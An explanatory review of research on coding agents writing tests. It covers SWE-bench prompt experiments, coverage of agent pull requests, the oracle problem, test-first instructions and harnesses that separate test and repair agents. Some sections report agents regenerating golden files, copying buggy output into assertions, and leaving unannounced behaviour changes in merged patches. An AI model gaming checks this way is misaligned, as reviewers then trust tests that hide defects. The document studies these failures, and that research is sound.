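Comparing models mixes the effect of testing with the models' other differences. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the prompt for the remaining 2,000 runs and kept the model and the issues the same. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new, runnable test file. They removed the sentence about edge cases from the prompt for Kimi and DeepSeek and told both models not to write new test files or scripts.

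| Model | Instruction | Issues solved | Gained / lost | 95% interval, in points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | 27 / 27 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | 17 / 22 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 317 → 304 | 43 / 56 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 300 → 291 | 48 / 57 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

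Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers pay by the token. When GPT-5.2 went from writing test files for almost no issues to writing them for almost all, it used more tokens and solved the same number of issues, although it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Without test files, Kimi read about half as many tokens per issue and solved 13 fewer issues, while DeepSeek read a third fewer tokens and solved 9 fewer issues. Gemini's token use did not change significantly, perhaps because it already wrote tests for most issues.

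None of the four differences in issues solved is statistically significant. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores every issue whose outcome stayed the same. If the new instruction made no difference, each of the remaining issues should be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Kimi had 99 of them, and 56 were losses, so the probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=56}^{99}\binom{99}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{99} \approx 0.23$$

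Chance alone would do this nearly one time in four, and correcting for four comparisons raises the figure to 0.91.

The tests could still help, because this experiment would usually fail to detect a real benefit of two or three percentage points. With 99 changed outcomes, the difference between gains and losses has a standard deviation of about 10 issues ($\sqrt{99}$) under pure chance. Kimi would have needed a net loss of about 20 issues, or four points, to reach significance even before the correction. People who compare models care about smaller gaps than that. Kimi's drop of 2.6 points equals the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in the earlier table. The intervals do make a large effect unlikely, such as Kimi losing ten points without its test files.

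Each model also ran only once per issue under each prompt. Results vary from run to run, so some of GPT-5.2's 27 gains and 27 losses would probably have appeared if the researchers had repeated the original prompt. Without that repeat, nobody can tell how many of these changes came from the tests. For some models, the software version or the service that ran the model also differed, because the original runs were public records. Chen and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to the prompt alone.

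The experiment also did not compare testing with no testing, because agents under the ban could still run the project's existing tests and try out code on the command line. Kimi still wrote test files for 151 of the 500 issues and DeepSeek for 73, which would weaken any effect of the ban.

Looking only at the issues where the ban worked probably makes it seem more harmful than it was. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek dropped its test files, it lost 49 and gained 28, which is much worse than the overall result. But on the 54 issues where it wrote no test file under either prompt, it lost 3 and gained 11, though its test writing had not changed. A likely reason is that an unusual number of the original runs without test files happened to go badly, and a second attempt went better. The 373 issues would then include an unusual number of original runs that had gone well, so some of the losses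 there were to be expected.

The benchmark could also hide a benefit that tests would bring on unfamiliar code. OpenAI's audit found that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems have flawed hidden tests, and testing is of little use to a model that has memorized the real fix.

These results suggest that, for these models on these issues, writing new test files led to at most a modest number of extra fixes and used considerably more tokens. If Kimi's loss of 13 issues is a real effect, its test files used about 12.6 million input tokens for each additional issue solved. That may be worthwhile for a company fixing a serious fault, but not for someone clearing a list of minor ones.

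No one seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models as of October 2026. The closest evidence comes from systems built around tests. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes an agent that uses several reproduction tests to diagnose a bug while the program runs. Averaged over several models, it resolved 75.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 2.0 points more than mini-SWE-agent, but cost $0.43 per issue compared with mini-SWE-agent's $0.23. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it beat the two agents it was compared with by at least 8 points. SWE-Doctor changes the agent's whole workflow, so its gains can't be credited to the tests alone. The quality of the tests also matters. In *ExecCritic* (2026), generated tests helped GPT-5.6, but a smaller Qwen model did worse with its own tests than with none.

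### What agents leave behind in real projects

The test files in a benchmark run are no longer needed once the run ends. In a real project, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's developers review and either merge or reject. If they merge it, any tests in it become part of the project, and people have to maintain them.

Agents include tests in roughly half of their pull requests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, examined about 33,600 pull requests by five agents in popular GitHub projects. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise comes from OpenAI's Codex, which first appears in the data in May. By July, Codex accounted for more than two thirds of the pull requests, and 58% of its pull requests included tests. Without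 Codex, the July share would be about 38%. Devin, the only agent present in January, stayed at around a third throughout.

Haque and colleagues also looked at whether anyone changed the tests again before the pull request closed. This happened in 4% of the relevant Codex pull requests and 59% of Devin's. Half of Codex's pull requests with tests closed within about a minute, which left little time for anyone to find fault with the tests, so its lower rate doesn't show that it writes better ones. The researchers also could not tell whether an agent or a person had made the later changes.

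A test file in a pull request may have little to do with the code submitted alongside it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) measured coverage, which is how much of the agents' new code is run by any test. It used 4,882 Java and Python pull requests from the same collection as Haque and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. Of the pull requests that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests.

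For merged pull requests that contained tests, the researchers ran the project's full test suite with and without the agent's changes to the tests. The agent's tests raised average coverage of the new lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. In 64% of the Java pull requests and 78% of the Python ones, the agent's tests added no coverage of the new code. In Java, this was often because the existing tests already ran every new line. That was rare in Python, where most of the pull requests without a gain contained new tests that ran other code.

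The biggest gap was in error-handling code, where tests missed 81% of the new Python lines and 86% of the new Java lines, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. If the bill-splitter's agent had added a rule for handling zero diners, the tests would probably never have run it.

Leaving about half of new code untested may be a habit of programmers in general more than of agents. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that showed none, all from the same 391 Java projects. Among pull requests that included tests, in the projects the researchers could build and run, tests covered 51.3% of the new lines in those with traces of an agent and 48.1% in those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

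When Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size within the same project, those made with agents included tests more often. In a typical project, 55.0% of the pull requests with agents changed tests, against 45.8% of the others, though in 114 of the 391 projects the raw rate was higher without agents. Across all projects combined, the rates are nearly equal, at 60.1% with agents and 59.4% without, because developers use agents more in projects where tests are less common.

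The tests in merged pull requests differ from the print-heavy files in Chen and colleagues' runs. Only 6.4% of the tests in agents' pull requests lacked an explicit check of the result, compared with 10.6% of the tests in people's. Some of that difference may arise because people put checks in separate helper functions, which were not counted. Among tests with at least one assertion, agents and people averaged nearly the same number, 2.39 and 2.36. Agents may well write tests differently when they expect others to keep the file. But reviewers also influenced what got merged, and people took part in many of these pull requests, so the comparison does not show what agents would have written alone.

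The two groups clearly differ in how they handle existing tests. Per 100 pull requests, about 7 to 10 more of those with agents added new tests than of those without, but 5 to 8 fewer changed existing tests and 1 to 4 fewer deleted them. An agent can add a test with only an idea of what the new code should do, but to change one it has to know why somebody wrote it. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Shang and others in which Claude Code and two other agents repaired failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed. These outdated tests give no error message, so an agent that reacts to failures has no reason to open the file.

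## Why can an agent's test pass when the code is wrong?

A test compares what the code does with an expected result, so wrong code can pass if the expected result is also wrong. Finding a trustworthy source for expected results is difficult, and software engineers call this the oracle problem. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), generating inputs that run is now fairly practical, but writing assertions that capture what the code should do, rather than what it does, remains a fundamental challenge.

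An agent can get an expected result from its reading of the request or from the code itself. For the bill-splitter, it might reason that "fairly" means "equally" and calculate a third of 100.00. It might also run the function and paste the output into the test. Both routes lead to the same line:

```python
assert split_bill(100.00, 3) == [33.33, 33.33, 33.33]
```

The test passes either way, and a reviewer can't tell from the line which one the agent did. Wrong code can also pass a test whose expected result is correct. If the agent only tests a bill of 90.00, the code correctly returns three shares of 30.00 and the missing cent never appears.

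A test can pass on wrong code because it copies the code's current behaviour, because it omits the decisive case, or because the test and the code rest on the same misreading of the request. These causes need different fixes. Hiding the code from whoever writes the test prevents the copying but not the misreading, and a test with correct expected results will still pass if it never tries an input on which the code goes wrong.

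### Tests that copy what the code does

Long before language models, test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop ran a program and asserted whatever it output, which assumes that the program is correct. A language model could do better because it can read a description of what the program is for. But *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a review of the field, looked at 20 approaches that use language models to generate test oracles and found that 75% included the program under test in the prompt.

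*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) tested whether seeing the code affects how a model judges assertions. The researchers gave a model some code and an assertion and asked whether the assertion was correct. The model recognised correct assertions less reliably when the code contained a bug. It explained one wrong verdict by saying that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. These results are two years old. Even so, the model-generated tests in that work had more potential to detect faults than EvoSuite's.

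A follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026), studied models that write the code and then the tests. Tests written after faulty code tended to repeat its faults, so the tests matched the code and hid the defect. These tests detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. Since the independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults, copying explains only a small part of the failures.

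In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026), however, five models wrote oracles for ten real bugs in a Java library, and the oracles agreed with the requirement more than with the code. The researchers had written each requirement by hand after comparing the buggy version with the fixed one, so the models received a description of the behaviour that the bug affected. A user's request seldom contains such a description. Ma and Eisty call the study a preliminary pilot.

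#### Regenerated output files

Some projects store a program's expected output in a file, often called a golden file or snapshot, and their tests compare new output with it. When the output changes, a developer or an agent can regenerate the file by running the program and saving the result. The test then passes even if the new output is wrong, because the expected output came from the code being tested.

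*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 changes in which six coding agents tried to make software faster. Of the 472 changes that touched tests, 30% adapted existing tests to the new code. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's Codex and 19% for GitHub's Copilot. Most of Codex's 70 adaptations were regenerated files, but 44 of the 70 came from a single project, the programming language Mochi, so they are weak evidence of how Codex treats tests in other projects.

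In one of the Mochi changes, Codex made the language's virtual machine use specialised instructions for whole numbers and decimals. In the tests, it only renamed instructions in six golden files, for example from `Add` to `AddInt`. That update was legitimate because the output was supposed to change, and a reviewer can check a handful of renamed instructions by eye. The updated tests confirm that the new instructions appear but give no evidence that the program runs faster, which was the purpose of the change.

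#### Tests that lock in unneeded code

When an agent adds something nobody asked for and then writes a test based on its finished code, the test can also turn that addition into a requirement.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, estimated how much unneeded code there is in patches that pass their tests. They took patches by 18 models that had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, divided each into blocks of changed lines, and removed one block at a time. They counted a block as unneeded if the hidden tests still passed without it and it did not reproduce behaviour found in the developers' own fix. By this standard, 2,717 of 15,191 blocks were unneeded.

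The researchers then simulated a clean-up that removed a block whenever the agents' own tests still passed without it. The clean-up removed 1,899 of the unneeded blocks. Another 617, or 23%, stayed because an agent's test failed without them. The last 201 stayed because the procedure never removes all the code from a patch.

Suppose the agent fixing the bill-splitter also makes it reject negative bills and adds a test for that. Nobody asked for the rule, but a developer who later wants to split a refund will see a failing test and may conclude that the rule was deliberate. But some of the 617 blocks may be welcome, because the hidden tests and the developers' fix don't cover everything a project might want. All of these patches had passed the hidden tests, so the 617 are not false passes by the benchmark's standard.

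Agents often have the opportunity to copy the code's current output into a test as the expected result. In 52.0% of 5,439 patches that included tests, all of the surviving tests were written after the last necessary change to the code. A test was recorded failing before the fix and passing afterwards in only 8.7% of the patches. The true share is probably higher, since an agent may reproduce the bug with a temporary script and then delete it. Chen and colleagues found that agents also print about five values for every assertion they write, so they have often already seen the current output when they choose an expected result.

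### Tests that leave out the decisive case

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) describes a bug in jsoup, a Java library for handling web pages. A function for copying an object did not copy the object's internal lists, so the original and the copy shared them. A test that only compares the copy with the original would pass. To expose the bug, the test has to change the original after copying it and then assert that the copy has stayed the same. Without that assertion, the test would still pass because the faulty code never crashes.

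Sometimes a test passes because it leaves out an ordinary input that would have exposed the bug. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that repairs code using tests it generated itself. In two cases the repaired code, which handled web request headers, rejected every value that contained a space. The generated test passed because it tried only `en-US`, but the code would have rejected a valid value such as `gzip, deflate`.

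#### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing can find such gaps by introducing a small artificial bug, called a mutant, into working code and rerunning the tests. If a test that passed before now fails, it has caught the mutant. If every test still passes, the tests would also miss a real bug of that kind.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, uses a crude version of this. In 90 of its tasks, an agent has to write tests for some behaviour of a real project. The agent gets a description in ordinary language, finds the relevant code and lists the tests it has added. Those tests must pass on the working code and fail when the relevant code is replaced by a stub that does nothing. An LLM judge also uses a rubric written by experts to check whether the tests cover what the task asked for.

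In one task, the function under test applies a user's rules to incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document manager. The benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`, and GPT-5.4's test still passed. The test used messages already marked as read, which the correct function leaves alone. It asserted that the result is 0, that the number of calls is 0 and that two messages remain in the mailbox, and all three are also true with the replacement. The reference tests failed with the replacement because they used unread messages that the rule should mark as read, or messages it should delete or move.

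The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.4 in Codex, succeeded on 44% of the test-writing tasks, averaged over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 43% in a minimal harness and 39% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, succeeded on 19%. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents usually tested what a function should do and rarely what it should not do or what it should leave unchanged. Stronger models wrote fewer and more precisely targeted tests.

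Those scores are from May 2026 and don't cover models released since. Current models probably score higher, since each new version of Claude Opus from 4.1 to 4.7 did better than the last on a 30-task subset. But *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, finds that coding agents still struggle to write strong test suites from specifications.

Goel and colleagues tested subtler errors in code written by newer models. They made 1,962 small changes, such as altering a constant or deleting a statement, to code that agents had written for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tests that the agents had added caught 68.1% of these changes, compared with 45.6% for the projects' existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 changes that the hidden tests missed.

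In the clean-up experiment, the researchers could rerun the agent's tests on their own for 2,495 patches, and they used those tests to decide which blocks of code to remove. Afterwards, 13% of the patches failed the hidden tests although the agent's tests still passed. These failures must all have come from the 1,027 patches with more than one block, because the procedure leaves single-block patches alone. About a third of those multi-block patches broke while the agent's tests still passed. Most of the wrongly removed code handled behavior that neither the agent's tests nor the existing ones exercised.

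Mutation testing treats the original code as correct and checks only whether the tests fail when someone breaks it. It can find tests that leave out a case, but a test that expects a wrong result can still score well. For example, the equal-shares test for the bill-splitter would easily pass SWE Atlas's stub check, because a function that returns nothing does not return three shares of 33.33.

#### Tests for faster code

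When a change is meant to speed up a program, the slow version already gives the right answers, so a test of the improvement has to fail on the slow code. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes of this kind. The agents' tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed. Only two changes came with tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

In one change to rsbuild, a tool for building websites, Copilot added a test that gave a function 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old code needed about 0.04 milliseconds. A slowdown would fail the test only if it made the function more than 2,000 times slower.

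Of the 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the researchers' standard, three fell short of the claimed speed-up, and nine showed no significant gain or slowed the program. Fourteen also changed the program's results or behaviour in ways that their descriptions did not mention. A faster search in a Java library could no longer find a key if the keys had been added in descending order. A rate limiter, which is supposed to block clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. The agents' tests included none of these inputs. The tests ran a median of 89% of the changed lines, so high coverage did little to catch these errors.

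Qi and colleagues chose these 30 changes because they included tests and were easy to build and run. This favoured small, self-contained optimisations whose gains can easily disappear, so the proportion of changes that fail to deliver a gain may be lower elsewhere.

Ordinary test suites have similar gaps. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) compared bugs in software libraries for language models with the libraries' existing tests. For 41.7% of the bugs, the tests ran the faulty function but never under the conditions that triggered the bug. The tests missed another 25.9% even though they ran every faulty line, because the oracle (the check that decides whether a result is correct) was inadequate or wrong.

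### Tests that share the code's misreading

An agent can misread a task because one sentence is missing. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) removed details from programming tasks that had complete requirements. One task, about a stack of cards, originally stated that the stack always has at least one card, and the model solved it. Without that sentence, the model didn't ask about the gap and wrote code based on a wrong interpretation. If an agent then writes tests from the same interpretation, the wrong code will pass them.

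Code and tests based on the same misreading of a request go wrong on the same inputs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, an engineering term for parts that fail together because they share a weakness. It can happen without any copying or carelessness about edge cases, because even thorough tests check the code against the agent's reading of the request, which may be wrong.

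Code can also pick up a mistake that at first only the test had. The self-evaluation system with the header bug wrote its tests before the code. For a program meant to list a directory's contents, one test required the list to include the directory's own name, which the standard command would not print. The system revised the program until the test passed. Of the 291 repairs the system kept, 11 did better on the generated tests but worse on the benchmark's. Ten of the 11 came from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of those ten, eight involved a wrong expectation and two a missing case. The problem was uncommon, at 3.8% of the repairs, but it shows how a repair loop can break correct code to satisfy a wrong test.

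When a test fails, someone has to decide whether the agent misread the request or the request was unclear. TestSuiteBench's instructions for sorting failed tests are to ignore a test that is based on a misread sentence or requires an incidental value, and to improve a specification that is incomplete, ambiguous or misleading. If the code and the test share the same misreading, the test passes and this review never happens.

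#### What a passing test is worth

The effect of a shared misreading on the value of a test is easy to calculate with made-up numbers. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 60 of them are right. Its tests pass 90% of the right patches, which is 54. If they also pass 30% of the 40 wrong ones, another 12 get through. A patch that passes is then right with probability

$$\frac{54}{54+12} = \frac{54}{66} \approx 82\%$$

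Now suppose that a shared misreading raises the pass rate of wrong patches to 70%. This time 28 wrong patches get through, and the probability falls to

$$\frac{54}{54+28} = \frac{54}{82} \approx 66\%$$

Before running any tests, the user could have been 60% confident in a patch. Passing the tests raises that to only 66%, although they still pass 90% of correct patches, as before. If they also passed 90% of wrong patches, a pass would not raise the user's confidence at all.

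The 30% is close to the 32% of mutants that got past the agents' tests in Goel and colleagues' study. But mutants are mechanical changes unrelated to how an agent reads a request, so they resemble the case without a shared misreading. Real mistakes by the agent that wrote the tests could get through more often, and no study covered here measures how much more often.

Adding more tests works well if their errors are independent. If two tests each pass 90% of the right patches and 30% of the wrong ones, then out of 60 right patches and 40 wrong ones, an average of 48.6 right and 3.6 wrong pass both. Confidence that a passing patch is right rises to 93%.

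With a shared misreading, the extra tests do much less. One way to arrive at the 70% is to suppose that two thirds of the wrong patches rest on the misreading. A test based on the same misreading can't distinguish them from right patches, so it passes 90% of them. It passes 30% of the remaining wrong patches as before. After $k$ tests, the probability that a surviving patch is right is

$$P_k = \frac{60 \cdot 0.9^k}{60 \cdot 0.9^k + 26.7 \cdot 0.9^k + 13.3 \cdot 0.3^k}$$

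The last term, for ordinary mistakes, soon becomes negligible. The term for misread patches shrinks only as fast as the term for correct patches, so the probability cannot exceed $60/86.7$, or 69%.

| Tests passed | Independent errors | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 66% |
| 2 | 93% | 68% |
| 3 | 98% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 69% |

An agent could write a thousand tests for the bill-splitter, with different totals and numbers of diners, and all of them would require equal shares. A single test that didn't come from the agent's reading of the task, such as one based on the user's remark that the shares have to cover the bill, would do more to expose the mistake. CodeT's method of choosing among solutions relies on errors being independent.

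A second agent may interpret the task the same way as the first. If it sees the first agent's code, explanations or tests, it may adopt that agent's interpretation. *Who Verifies the Builder?* adds that two agents running on the same model share training data and tendencies even when neither sees the other's work, and treats the size of that effect as an open question.

### When current behaviour is the right standard

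Programmers often want to change code without changing what it does, for example when they reorganise it to make it easier to maintain (refactoring) or move it to a new version of a library. The existing behaviour is then the requirement, so a test that records it is the right tool. SWE-bench's hidden tests for breakage work this way.

SWE Atlas uses the same principle for its 70 refactoring tasks. It runs the project's tests before and after the agent's change and penalises the agent if any relevant test goes from passing to failing. It also adds hidden tests for each task. Most models would pass 60% to 80% of the tasks on tests alone, but their scores drop by roughly 15 to 40 points when a judge also applies the rubric. Agents often left old code in place or did only part of the reorganisation, which the tests didn't detect because the program still worked.

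Recorded behaviour also exposed the hidden changes in the speed-up study. Qi and colleagues generated new tests for the changed code and compared the results from the old and new versions. The results differed in 24 of the 30 merged changes. In ten of these the difference was intended or harmless, and the other 14 were the unannounced changes in behaviour. The old code was a good oracle because a speed-up should not change the answers. For the same reason, it was reasonable for the agents' functional tests to pass on both versions, but they tried too few inputs and could not show whether the code was faster.

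Recording current behaviour is also useful when the code is already right. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that an agent can implement a request correctly but test only the parts it had in mind. A later change could then break the untested parts without any test failing. Tests that record how those parts behave now would protect them.

This protection works only if the results were recorded before the change. If an agent regenerates the golden files as part of its refactoring, they record the new behaviour, mistakes included. The recorded behaviour must also have been correct. If somebody had recorded the original bill-splitter's output, three shares of 33.33, the test would fail as soon as an agent fixed the missing cent. The test wouldn't show whether the agent had broken something or the recorded result was part of the bug, so the agent would have to decide.

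## Does it help to write the tests first, or to have another agent write them?

An agent that writes its tests before any code exists can't copy the code's output into them. It can still misread the request. An agent that takes "fairly" to mean "equally" will write a test that expects three shares of 33.33, whether it writes the test before or after the code. If a second agent writes the tests, the request is read twice, which helps only if the second reading is better than the first.

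Willison (2026) recommends having coding agents write tests first, and calls the instruction "Use red/green TDD" a "pleasingly succinct way to get better results out of a coding agent." TDD is test-driven development, Kent Beck's method, and "red/green" means running each test to see it fail before writing the code that makes it pass. Running the test first exposes any test that already passes, which can't be checking behaviour that nobody has written yet.

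### What agents do when told to write tests first

In *agentic testing*, Dan Luu (2026) tried the instruction on a demanding task, implementing the data compression format Zstd in the programming language Rust. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5.6 Sol. Luu compared 26 prompts that differed only in a short addition, such as "Use test-driven development", the name of a testing library, or nothing. Luu also tried four longer instruction files, called skills. Luu ran each of these 30 conditions 80 times at each of two reasoning settings, and counted a run as a success if the finished program passed every hidden test.

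No condition was far ahead of the rest. The default prompt, which gave no advice about testing, did well above average. Luu ranked the 30 conditions from worst to best, with TDD seventh and the default 22nd. TDD also underperformed on a second task, implementing the email protocol IMAP. A later version of the post, *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, puts that experiment at 40 runs per condition.

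The ranking is noisy, and Luu warns against reading much into it. The joke prompt "Make no mistakes" ranked three places above the default, although Luu could see no difference in how the agents behaved. Two of the three best scores came from property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks a general rule on each, such as that unpacking a compressed file returns the original. But QuickCheck, a library for the same technique, ranked one place below TDD. Tools for mathematical proof and modelling were spread throughout the list, and agents mostly used them to prove things that had little to do with the likely bugs.

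The TDD instruction changed how agents worked. In 67 of the 160 TDD runs, the agent had at least one failing test before it wrote a substantial part of the program, compared with none of the 160 default runs. The other 93 TDD runs did not meet even this loose standard for working test-first, and only a few runs followed the short cycle of test, code, test. Luu's result is therefore better evidence about the effect of the instruction than about the effect of TDD done properly.

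Agents in the TDD runs wrote about twice as many tests, but many of the tests were weak. For example, Zstd can split data into four streams, with a table for finding them, and the TDD programs failed the hidden test of this feature more often. The agents had tested it, but often with four identical, trivial streams, so a program could pass even if it mixed them up. Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, suspects that a tester who hasn't seen the code knows less about which cases will be hard. That is plausible, but agents that Luu told to use Verus, a proof tool, wrote the same kind of weak test.

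*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a smaller trial in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs with and without instructions to use test-driven development (TDD). Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs without knowing which were which. It found no clear difference, though it more often put the programs written without TDD slightly ahead. The TDD runs used roughly three to eight times as many tokens, many of them cheap re-reads of earlier text. The ranking is weak evidence because the trial had only five comparisons, and three of them reused the same two non-TDD programs.

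In one task, agents had to turn raw records into a report containing both dollar amounts and headcounts. An agent following test-driven development (TDD) added the headcounts into the dollar total and wrote a test that required the incorrect total. An agent working without TDD also mixed headcounts into dollars, but its tests never checked the total. Writing the test first did not prevent the misreading, and anyone who later corrected the total would have seen a test fail. In some TDD runs, the tests generated their expected answers by running the code they were supposed to check, so telling an agent to use TDD doesn't reliably stop it from copying the code's output into its tests either.

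### How much the order matters

Konstantinou gives the best evidence that tests get worse when their writer has seen the code. The experiment started from faulty solutions that five models had written to Python problems. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation, with the faulty code still in view, or in a new conversation with only the task description. Every model caught more faults in the new conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points. A fault counted as caught only if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

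Models seem to rely on the code as soon as they can see it. Tests based on both the code and the task description caught only 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Tests based on the description alone caught a further 13.2 points. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question its own tests, did not close the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to question its tests, it wrote almost twice as many and still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone. In many cases, tests written from the description reached the faulty behaviour less often than the others, so they probably caught more faults because their expected results were more accurate.

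An agent doing test-driven development only partly meets the conditions of this experiment, because it writes its first test without any code to look at but can see existing code when it writes later ones. Konstantinou also did not measure whether better tests led to better programs. The 25% catch rate of the independently written tests is not typical, because the experiment deliberately used faults that are hard to find.

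*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did evaluate the resulting programs. It compared a prompt that asks for tests before code with other ways of making a model think first, using 224 short programming problems. The figures are the share of problems solved with one submission.

| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code directly | 53.1% | 45.4% | 39.6% |
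| Reason step by step, then write the code | 67.4% | 67.5% | 43.0% |
| Test-first prompt without the instruction to write tests | 68.4% | 67.3% | 43.8% |
| Test-first prompt | 70.0% | 67.9% | 44.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from any form of thinking before coding. The instruction to write tests adds 0.6 to 1.7 points. GPT-5-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so writing tests may partly have served as extra thinking time for that model.

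Yu and colleagues also had the models write 455 missing functions in real projects, with the projects' own tests hidden. GPT-5-mini solved 69.9% when it wrote tests first and then made a single attempt at the code, compared with 68.4% when it wrote the code directly. For DeepSeek, writing tests first raised the rate from 73.6% to 76.5%. Their full system reached 78.2% with GPT-5-mini and 90.8% with DeepSeek, but it also ran the tests and revised both tests and code for up to ten rounds. Most of the functions it still got wrong passed the agent's own tests. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent not fully understanding the task, which writing tests first cannot fix.

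Telling an agent to work test-first may also lead it to break more existing code. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested a small Qwen model, compressed to fit on consumer hardware, on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The model resolved 31% of the issues with or without test-first instructions, but with them its patches broke 9.9% of the existing tests that should have kept passing, up from 6.1%. A third version of the agent also received a file showing which existing tests belonged to which code. It broke only 1.8% of those tests and resolved 29% of the issues.

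Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to check more than they need a procedure. Their percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Of the 799 tests that broke under the TDD instructions, 683 came from four patches that each broke every existing test for their issue. The agent with the file submitted no patch for any of those four issues. On all the others, it broke 155 tests, compared with 116 under the TDD instructions alone. The share of patches that broke at least one test was similar without TDD instructions (26 of 86) and with them (25 of 75).

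### Tests the agent was given

Much of TDD's reputation comes from settings in which a person decides what the tests should require. The Thoughtworks article distinguishes three arrangements: a person writes the tests, a person approves tests the agent wrote, or the agent does everything itself. According to the article, the third is now by far the most common. It is also the only one in which only the agent states what the code should do.

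Agents can resolve many more issues when they are given tests than when they write their own. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work of passing a set of tests among several specialised agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the system resolved 94.3% of the issues when it received the benchmark's hidden tests and 68.0% when it had to write its own. GPT-5 repaired the code in both cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests in the second.

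The system resolved 93.3% of the issues for which every generated test was valid, meaning that the test failed on the original code and passed after the developers' fix. Han and colleagues conclude that repairing code is close to solved and that the remaining obstacle is writing correct tests.

That conclusion is too strong, because the hidden tests also decide whether a patch counts as a success. An agent that can see them learns every detail they require, including names such as `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions. The 93.3% figure doesn't have this problem, but an issue clear enough for a model to write valid tests is probably also easier to fix. Even so, part of the 26-point gap must come from the information in people's tests about the behaviour they wanted.

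Good tests don't guarantee good code either. On SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark, Han and colleagues gave the hidden tests to four other systems running on GPT-4.1, which resolved 48% to 61% of the issues, compared with 88.8% for TDFlow. *Tests as Prompt* (2025) used tests as the task description for 18 models and found that they most needed to improve at following instructions and learning from the text in their prompts. The models struggled particularly with long sets of tests.

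### Having a second agent write the test

If nobody supplies tests, a second agent can write them without seeing the first agent's work. Asking for an independent check often isn't enough. Luu wrote a skill that told agents to work out risky results again in a fresh context, and they almost never did. In another condition, Luu told agents to audit their finished code, and 42 of the 160 runs used a separate agent to do it. Those runs scored worse than the others, perhaps because agents sought help when the work was already going badly.

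*ExecCritic*, which researchers at Microsoft and two universities published in September 2026, builds the separation into the harness. It works as follows:

1. A Test agent receives the issue and the buggy code but no attempted fix. It writes a test, the exact command for running it, and a short description of the behaviour it checks.
2. The harness runs the test on the buggy code. If the test passes there or does not run properly, the Test agent can try again, up to five submissions in all. The harness keeps the first valid test that fails.
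3. The harness freezes that test, so nobody can edit it from then on.
4. A Repair agent works separately from the same issue and code and writes a patch. The harness applies the patch and the test to a clean copy of the project and runs the test.
5. If the test fails, the Repair agent sees the output and can revise the code, up to five times. As soon as the test passes, the harness submits the patch.

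If the Repair agent judges the test to be wrong, it can also submit a patch that still fails it. After the fifth revision, the harness submits the latest patch regardless. If the Test agent never produces a test that fails on the buggy code, the Repair agent's first patch goes straight to the benchmark's hidden tests.

One of the issues comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The code was supposed to raise an error if an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The Repair agent's first patch checked the type only if `real_apps` counted as true. Python counts an empty list as false, so an empty list raised no error even though a list was the wrong type. The Test agent had written a test that used an empty list and checked for the error, and the first patch failed it. The Repair agent then changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, which covers the empty list,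 and the new patch passed the test.

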